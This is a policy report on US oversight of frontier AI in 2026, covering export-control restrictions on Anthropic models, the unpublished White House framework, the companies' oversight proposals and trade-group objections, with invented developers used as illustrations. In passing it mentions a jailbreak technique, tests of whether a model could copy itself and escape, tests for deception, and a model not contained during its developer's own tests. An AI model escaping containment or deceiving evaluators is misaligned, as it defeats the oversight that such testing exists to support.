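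Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

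Here the government did have a statute to cite. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately and without public consultation. The letter therefore imposed an actual licence requirement, though formally only for foreign access.

It is doubtful that the law covers that access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. Under the regulations, showing controlled source code to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its code or numerical parameters.

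Commerce could reply that a rival laboratory might collect enough answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unpersuasive because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves be controlled "technology", but he says a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

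### GPT-5.6 and the lifting of the restrictions

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved partners instead of holding the open launch it had planned. Sam Altman wrote that this was "at the request of the US government". No order compelled the company, and no official cited a law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. OpenAI has not said so, but other evidence supports this claim. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, companies feared that lobbying too hard for clarity could bring export controls on them.

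On the same day, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed organisations and their foreign employees. He wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 stayed blocked, and the government did not explain why. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that both Anthropic models were available again by early August, after the company had strengthened their security with the government.

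In June, Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, called the restrictions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That proved too strong, as GPT-5.6 was held back for only 13 days. An unnamed executive spoke of a "de facto European-style licensing regime", although the EU's rules do not require approval for releases.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later it briefed selected companies, told them it would not publish the document, and did not let attendees photograph the text. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

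Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the document would change as the technology developed. National security is a persuasive reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer who knows the test can prepare a model to pass it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The likelihood of change is a weak reason, because agencies can publish a rule and amend it later. A columnist at Semafor suggested that officials were hiding little because they had not yet worked much out.

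People at the briefing have given a rough account of the framework. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national-security risks, but neither term is clearly defined, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). While officials from several agencies conduct the review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' use of the model. That might help prevent failures before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The final text contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

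Smaller firms complained that the threshold is classified. To find out whether Fernhill 4 is covered, for example, Fernhill would have to ask the government, and by asking it would enter the process. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, sees this as one way a voluntary scheme moves towards compulsion. A firm that was never briefed may not know enough to take part. The framework excludes open-weight models for now, so their developers avoid the review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

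The public knows even less. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of AI companies, objected that people cannot scrutinise the benchmarks or see which firms shaped the framework. The government also keeps its evaluations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13-day delay made GPT-5.6 any safer.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed the letter, released as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), as did Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The groups accept that the government may withhold some portions for security, but they want to see the standards, requirements and procedures, partly because sharing the text only with the largest companies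 could lead to regulatory capture. They also write that early access carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The order gives officials no such power, though the fear was reasonable after June.

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House later turned to a separate voluntary accord, signed on 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

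### Why both sides cite the episode

Opponents of licensing see these months as an example of how officials use power over releases. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Sacks defended the action against Anthropic, but after the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back, he warned that the country would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If so, keeping American models from foreigners offers little protection.

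Opponents can also point to signs of favouritism. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the controls on Anthropic while the company was fighting his department in court. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not concerned with Anthropic alone, but unlike the order to Anthropic, it was not binding.

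The Center for American Progress shares the fear of favouritism. It imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that Congress should pass a law letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. On this view, the government intervened in release decisions even without a statute. Anthropic negotiated because it had no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials to decide on Fable 5 and no set procedure for appeal.

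Some in the industry came to a similar view. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, saw "a real need for a formal process" in place of "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". He wanted the federal government to codify a framework, which need not include a licence.

Export control is already a licensing system with written limits, and the Commerce Department used it in a case that it may not cover. The new AI law that supporters want would not prevent a repeat unless Congress made it the only way to restrict a release, or attached the same safeguards to every way of doing so. The Center for American Progress asks for such safeguards, with disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used". Opponents of licensing also have a reason to want them, because defeating every licensing bill would leave the Commerce Department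 free to send another letter.

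## What oversight do the largest AI companies accept?

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal oversight in early June 2026, shortly before the Commerce Department's letter shut down Anthropic's newest models. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* concludes that all three want a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. The proposals agree less than this suggests. All three accept outside testing, but OpenAI's blueprint would not let the tester stop a release. Anthropic presents that power as an option, with several possible restraints, and Hassabis would introduce it only after a voluntary trial.

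### OpenAI's changing position

At the 2023 hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were in charge. Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Under his proposal, a model would also have to pass specific tests before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would then audit whether it met the standards. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of going out of business would make companies behave, and Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

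Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which he said might take a long time. He did not want them for the models of the day, so OpenAI's products at the time would not have needed the licence it was asking for. Not every company would go even that far. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that no new agency was necessary and argued for rules on particular high-risk uses.

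In May 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, Senator Ted Cruz asked how a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would affect the race with China. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to the hearing record in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this with his earlier support for licences, and his position had indeed changed. But Cruz had described an extreme version, and Altman's reasons were mostly about training data, infrastructure, chips and premature standards. He hardly mentioned safety reviews. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

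OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) brings back the compulsory tests and the independent audits of 2023, but drops the licence and no longer requires models to pass the tests. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the safety rules, including their own frameworks. They would face "enforceable consequences" for failures, though the blueprint doesn't specify how severe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tests models by agreement, would evaluate the most capable ones before release, once it had enough staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

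Suppose CAISI found the lower 88 per cent figure for Fernhill 4's filters and recommended access for vetted security firms only. Fernhill could still release the model to everyone in March, as long as it published the finding and its response. Customers could then go elsewhere, and a court could later ask why the company ignored the warning. But Fernhill will still release the model if a few months of sales are worth more to it than the damage to its reputation.

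Fatima Faisal Khan critiques the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She compares this arrangement to a well-funded government red team (testers who try to break a system) with a disclosure requirement. She points out that, because of the deadline, the evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with releases. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development.

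The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that wanted government customers would have to submit its models. As worded, though, the ban depends on whether a system was evaluated, not on the result.

OpenAI's later statements are harder to reconcile. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) repeated the company's view that state laws should lead to a national standard. In a Financial Times article summarised by Axios, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This certification is closer to a licence than anything in the blueprint. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he also wants government to control the tools for slowing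 AI development and decide whether to use them.

On 9 September, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The company had already asked for compulsory evaluations and audits in its June blueprint.

### Anthropic's conditional power to block

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework about a week after OpenAI's blueprint. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report,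 have access to the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

The blocking power is more tentative than press accounts suggest. Axios writes that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency able to block a release immediately, "from Day 1". The framework says that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and it allows legislators to begin with something lighter. In the main version it describes, an agency could act if it identified one of four violations:

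1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the deployed models, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists restraints that legislators could place on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for every remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

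Under that last restraint, officials could not hold back Fernhill 4 just because their own engineers found the 88 per cent figure alarming. They would need a finding from Fernhill or its evaluator, or a defect in the evaluation. The framework ties the evaluator's review to the most recent risk report rather than to each launch, so the finding might arrive after March. The scheme is therefore closer to an audit with a power to halt than to pre-release approval. It would guard against unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received days later, but only by relying heavily on evaluators. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

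Anthropic says it already submits its systems to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, so compulsory testing might change little for it. Penalties and a power to block deployment would be new burdens, and the company has since drafted a bill that addresses both.

### Google DeepMind's standards body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would probably provide most of the money. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The scheme would develop in stages:

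1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that reaches the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests them for cyber, biological and other dangers, as well as for signs of deception, and works with federal agencies and national laboratories on the tests that concern national security.
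3. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", a model must pass it before deployment in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body tightens the rules and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The third stage is pre-release approval. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body with the power to screen the most advanced models. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the assessment had been shown to work. Developers that preferred the voluntary stage could keep finding faults in the tests, some of them real. He also does not name a penalty for releasing a model that failed. In the voluntary stage, "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could cooperate by handing over its model two days before launch.

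### How far the FINRA comparison holds

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which pay for it mainly through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine firms, order them to repay customers, expel them, and suspend or bar individual brokers, but it can't bring criminal charges.

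FINRA's record includes large penalties and serious failures. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, so an industry-funded body can punish a prominent member. But FINRA's own review committee reported in 2009 that between 2003 and 2005 staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's group, which turned out to be part of a fraud of about $7 billion. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Egan, Matvos and Seru, found that roughly a third of advisers with a record of misconduct were repeat offenders. Of the advisers who lost their jobs over misconduct, 44 per cent were working in the industry again within a year.

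An AI standards body would have far fewer members than FINRA. No single broker provides enough of FINRA's funding to threaten its budget, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so each might supply a fifth of the AI body's budget. FINRA also doesn't test every financial product before sale. It admits firms, registers brokers and checks their conduct against rules built up over decades. Hassabis's body would have to judge each new model, using methods that scientists are still developing. If FINRA misses a fraud, the victims may recover some of their money, but the harm from a missed AI risk, such as an engineered pandemic, might not be reversible.

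FINRA also owes much of its strength to federal law. A firm that trades securities with the public must normally be a member. Congress imposed that requirement in 1983, 44 years after FINRA's predecessor was registered, whereas Hassabis expects formal rules to follow "quickly" once his tests work. The SEC also backs FINRA and can bring its own cases, while CAISI has no power to punish. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that shut a model out of the American market could face the same objection. Hassabis's plan would therefore need both a statute and a public agency with real powers, even if a private body did much of the daily work.

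### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the White House accord

The other large developers have been less specific. At the 2025 hearing Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". But Microsoft signed the European Code of Practice, which includes a duty to use outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's proposal, Axios reports, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. Musk had also backed California's vetoed SB 1047. Hassabis's proposal begins with voluntary tests, and praising it does not commit either company to the compulsory stage.

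Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2026, according to Axios, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. If he is right, an authority that can withhold models increases the risk of such concentrated control. Meta also joined Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in signing an industry letter that favours open-weight models for the same reason.

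On 29 September Meta and xAI accepted a form of outside checking when they joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

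A company could therefore ignore its auditor's criticism without breaking any law. The accord may still influence behaviour, because directors who have read a bad report cannot later claim ignorance, and a company that falsely says it has kept its promises might be sued for deception. The accord moved Meta towards outside checks, but it required less of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than they had said over the summer they would accept as a legal requirement.

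| Company | Testing | Independent audit | Official approval | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compulsory federal evaluation before release, unless the evaluator misses its deadline | Compulsory, every year | Rejected in the June blueprint | Enforceable, but unspecified |
| Anthropic | Compulsory, by the developer and an outside evaluator | The evaluator publishes a review of the risk report | No general approval; a possible ban on further releases after a violation | Fines that scale with worldwide revenue |
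| Google DeepMind | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Outside auditors may help the standards body | Required pass at the compulsory stage | Exclusion from the US market; no fines specified |
| Microsoft | Outside testing under the EU Code | Unclear | Opposed in 2025; praised Hassabis's plan in 2026 | Unclear |
| xAI | Outside testing under the EU Code's safety chapter | Voluntary, under the accord | Unclear; Musk praised Hassabis's plan | Unclear |
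| Meta | Unclear; refused the EU Code | Voluntary, under the accord | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why companies might want rules

Real concern about the technology explains some of what the companies propose. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. It also says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. A company that wanted only legal protection would be unlikely to propose either. OpenAI likewise rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, though its blueprint is vaguer about what would replace them.

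Altman's record fits this explanation less well. In 2023 he said licences would become necessary as AI approached AGI. By 2025 the models were much more capable, yet he opposed prior approval. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood. Altman says he had come to fear government overreach. That could be sincere. Someone worried about both AI and officials might well design compulsory tests that give officials no veto. The timing of his statements is consistent with both accounts.

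The companies may also want one predictable rule. OpenAI's blueprint asks for "regulatory certainty", a fixed deadline for evaluations and a federal law that displaces state rules on the same risks. Hassabis published his plan after the government had restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, so he had recently seen what companies face without settled rules. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents predate both interventions and cannot be a response to them, although the White House had already objected to wider access to Mythos.

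Rules can also burden competitors more than the companies that propose them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. All three proposals focus on the most advanced developers, which weakens the claim that they would burden small firms in general. But Khan calls OpenAI's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups when they try to enter the frontier tier, so the burden would fall on the small firms most likely to become serious rivals.

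Chinese and open-weight developers could also be put at a disadvantage. OpenAI's procurement rule would keep their models off government systems unless the developers submitted to a recognised evaluation. According to Axios, Amodei has called for mandatory testing alongside tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China develop open-weight models. Both measures can be defended on security grounds, so any commercial benefit to the companies does not prove that it was their motive.

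One company can have all three motives, and its managers may not agree on which matters most. Better evidence would come from cases where the motives lead to different choices. A company that mainly wants one predictable rule should lose interest in a federal safety bill that leaves states free to go further. If it mainly wants an advantage over competitors, it should oppose public funding for new entrants' audits. Serious concern about catastrophe should lead it to support a regulator that can stop the company's models, and to delay a profitable release even when no official has asked.

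The fight over SB 1047 gives some limited evidence of companies' motives. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024 and argued that Congress, not California, should set such rules, which fits the wish for a single standard. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That fits real concern somewhat better, although the amendments had also made the bill easier for Anthropic to accept. Records of the specific changes companies privately ask legislators to make would be stronger evidence than their published essays. Companies will have many provisions to argue over in the Congress that convenes in January, including the power to block a release, the size thresholds and the fate of state laws.

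## Why do trade groups and open-model developers object?

Trade associations that represent technology companies in Congress and state legislatures are often more hostile to compulsory checks than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are. Between them, the associations, free-market think tanks and developers of open-weight models make four main objections: compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, approval slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on, nobody can specify the test that a safe model should pass, and licensing is poorly suited to models that anyone can download.

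### Associations that oppose review and associations that want a process

NetChoice (2026), which represents leading internet companies, is among the firmest opponents. In April it told a Tennessee Senate committee that a bill on large frontier developers would impose "sweeping, vague and unworkable mandates". It is wary even of voluntary review. When Trump signed his order in June, the group worried that later administrations would not keep his light-touch approach, according to MLex's *NetChoice warns future presidents could distort Trump cyber AI order* (2026).

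A year earlier, NetChoice had joined the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Chamber of Progress and R Street in a letter opposing the New York bill that became the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reports that they objected to the bill's "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime".

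Other associations want a federal process, though not necessarily a compulsory one. In July 2026 BSA (2026) asked the Senate Commerce Committee for "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that pose national security risks. But BSA has praised CAISI, the federal testing unit, for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". TechNet, a network of technology executives, said that America needs a federal framework for evaluating the security risks of AI models. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on such evaluations, as part of the conversation, but did not endorse it.

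The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2025) called for a national framework for overseeing frontier AI, and after the June restrictions its representative Paul Lekas asked for a "formal process". Yet in July it joined CCIA in opposing compulsory audits in Massachusetts. These positions are compatible, because a company that dislikes oversight may still want to know who can hold back its model, on what grounds and for how long. The improvised restrictions left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

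### Compliance costs and small firms

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and use it to keep rivals out. Lyons (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of pre-release compliance much more easily than a start-up can. He writes that economists were therefore less surprised than most when Altman asked for licences in 2023, though he doesn't doubt that Altman's worries about safety are sincere. He adds that if all developers must meet the same licence conditions, their products will be more similar and they will compete in fewer ways.

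The Massachusetts bill would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2027. CCIA and SIIA (2026) told legislators that this would burden small businesses and start-ups in particular, but gave no estimate of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $3 million a year. Of three invented developers, Fernhill has a yearly revenue of $4 billion, and Larkmoor and Pennywell are much smaller.

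| Developer | Yearly revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue if every developer must pay | Share if only developers above $500 million must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | $4 billion | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Larkmoor | $600 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pennywell | $20 million | 15% | Nothing |

Without a threshold, Pennywell bears 200 times Fernhill's burden. An auditor would need longer at Fernhill, the bigger company, but even if its audit cost ten times as much, Pennywell would still pay 20 times Fernhill's share of revenue. The threshold removes this problem, and no developer it covers pays more than 0.6 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with few sales might still fall under a rule that also counts research spending, as Anthropic's proposal does. But if the rule covers such start-ups only when they spend at least $1 billion a year on research, the audit would add at most 0.3 per cent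 to their research budgets.

The complaint about small firms is a poor fit for the Massachusetts bill, whose audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. It is much stronger against Jayapal's outline, which would require even small AI companies to get a charter. It also applies to some local bills. In testimony on ten measures before the New York City Council, the US Chamber of Commerce warns that broad definitions of terms such as "AI provider" and "chatbot" could cover routine customer-service and productivity software (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

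Pre-release approval could also hurt entrants in a way that an audit would not. While Fernhill waits for permission to release version 4, it still earns money from version 3. A start-up waiting to release its first product earns nothing. If it spends $20 million a month on staff and computing, a one-month wait costs it more than six audits would in this invented example. A high enough threshold would exempt the start-up, but it would also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

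Stigler's theory only partly explains how the large companies behave. OpenAI's support for audits fits the theory. But SIIA, whose members include leading AI companies, opposed an audit requirement that would apply only to large developers. Its members had little reason to let it oppose the requirement if they thought audits would protect them from competition.

### Delay and competition with China

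Trump postponed his first executive order in May partly because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The same argument is stronger against compulsory approval, since Chinese developers would not have to wait for an American agency. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even the voluntary 30-day review could delay access to new capabilities for companies that only use AI.

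A review sets a developer back less if its engineers can keep working on the next model in the meantime. Suppose Fernhill finishes a model every six months and each review takes one month. If the engineers can train version 5 while officials examine version 4, every model arrives one month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the agency has a backlog, or if work on the next model must also wait for permission, Fernhill falls further behind with each model. The China objection therefore applies strongly to a pause in development but only weakly to a short review with a firm deadline.

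Lyons also points to Europe, where he says heavy-handed regulation has delayed product launches and discouraged investment. But the EU does not require approval before a release, so any delays there are poor evidence of what an approval requirement would do.

Chinese developers don't work free of government permission either. They already face strict content controls and a licensing regime, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their numerical parameters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of three tests:

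- training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- a size of at least two trillion parameters
- a "global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

At the time, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four of the released models exceeded the size threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Exporters had to start registering covered transfers immediately, before the ministries settled the final rules.

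These controls weaken the claim that officials would hold back American companies while leaving their Chinese rivals unrestricted, but they don't show that both would face the same delay. The Chinese proposal concerns exports, and it is meant to protect intellectual property and state security as well as prevent misuse. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use many Chinese models through websites and other online services. He also stresses that the rules were still a draft, open for public comment until 15 November.

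Chips may affect the competition with China more than a 30-day review would. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power compared with American ones. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Washington agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia says it has since halted those shipments. Someone who opposes a 30-day review because it helps China should probably oppose such sales more strongly.

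### The search for a test

Lyons mainly objects that officials can't know what they are approving. He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, so its risks are bounded and researchers can measure them. A language model has billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of uses, so some of its failures are ones nobody has thought to look for. He gives the example of hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, which developers can't eliminate even with full access to their own models. Lyons concludes that a government certificate might reduce some risks but would give "at most a false sense of security".

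This is a good reason not to describe an approved model as safe, but a weaker reason not to test models at all, because a test that can't prove safety can still reveal a particular danger. Lyons himself praises Anthropic for discovering through its own tests that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws. A government evaluator with similar skill and access could make the same discovery, and the agency could refuse models that failed its tests without guaranteeing that the others were safe.

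Another worry is that officials would be too cautious, a complaint critics of the FDA have long made about medicines. An official who approves a harmful product can expect public blame, but few people notice the benefits they lose when an official refuses a good one. If no test settles whether a product is harmful, the official's safest choice is to ask for more evidence. The events of 2026 only partly support this worry. Officials left Fable 5 blocked without explaining why, but they cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, under an administration that badly wanted American companies to stay ahead.

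A law can change these incentives. With a deadline like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, officials would gain nothing by waiting, though an understaffed agency might then let a harmful model through by default. Legislators could also require officials to name the specific danger they found and defend that finding in court. This would make it difficult for officials to refuse without explanation, but it would not help with dangers that nobody had listed.

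Trade groups also argue that audit requirements are premature. CCIA and SIIA told Massachusetts that there is "no credible or standardized ecosystem" of auditors, and that the state should first study whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply and whether they should need a licence. Virginia has ordered such a study. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a 1 December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested that they draw on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The US Chamber told New York City that standards should come before enforcement.

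The request is partly reasonable, since Massachusetts would have given developers and auditors six months from the date of the letter, while Illinois gives them until 2028. But a study with no deadline could postpone audits indefinitely, and few firms will train specialists for audits that nobody is required to buy. Passing the requirement now with a later start date would give auditors a reason to prepare.

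Lyons would rely on liability and self-policing instead. He argues that companies know their models best and have commercial reasons to be careful when the stakes are high. His example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public, which no official had ordered. When harm occurs, lawsuits would show case by case which capabilities and design choices cause injury, and industry standards would develop from the results. He admits that this process would be slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it would adapt better to new technology.

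Liability is a serious alternative for common harms that victims can trace to a product. A court can learn a good deal from fifty cases of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, though it learns less if the companies settle in private. For a rare catastrophe, even the first case comes too late to prevent the harm. Lyons wrote about self-policing in May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that a leading developer could fail to contain a model during its own tests. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos is evidence that one company acted carefully once, but it doesn't show that competitors will do the same.

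### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within hours in June because both ran on computers under its control. Suppose Fernhill publishes the parameters of version 4. The filters that blocked dangerous requests run on Fernhill's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them. An engineer abroad removes the model's remaining tendency to refuse and passes the altered copy to a hosting company. If the agency suspends Fernhill's licence, Fernhill must stop work on version 5 but can't switch off the downloaded copies of version 4. The agency could try to license the engineer and the host too, but it may not know who they are or have any power over them.

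In July 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to the commerce secretary and the president's science adviser that cutting off foreign models could weaken the start-ups and give the AI giants a monopoly (*Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, The Indian Express). Two days later a group of mostly larger companies published a letter defending open-weight models more broadly, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) links this second letter to the possible ban, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed when he shared the letter.

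Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the 25 original signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic.

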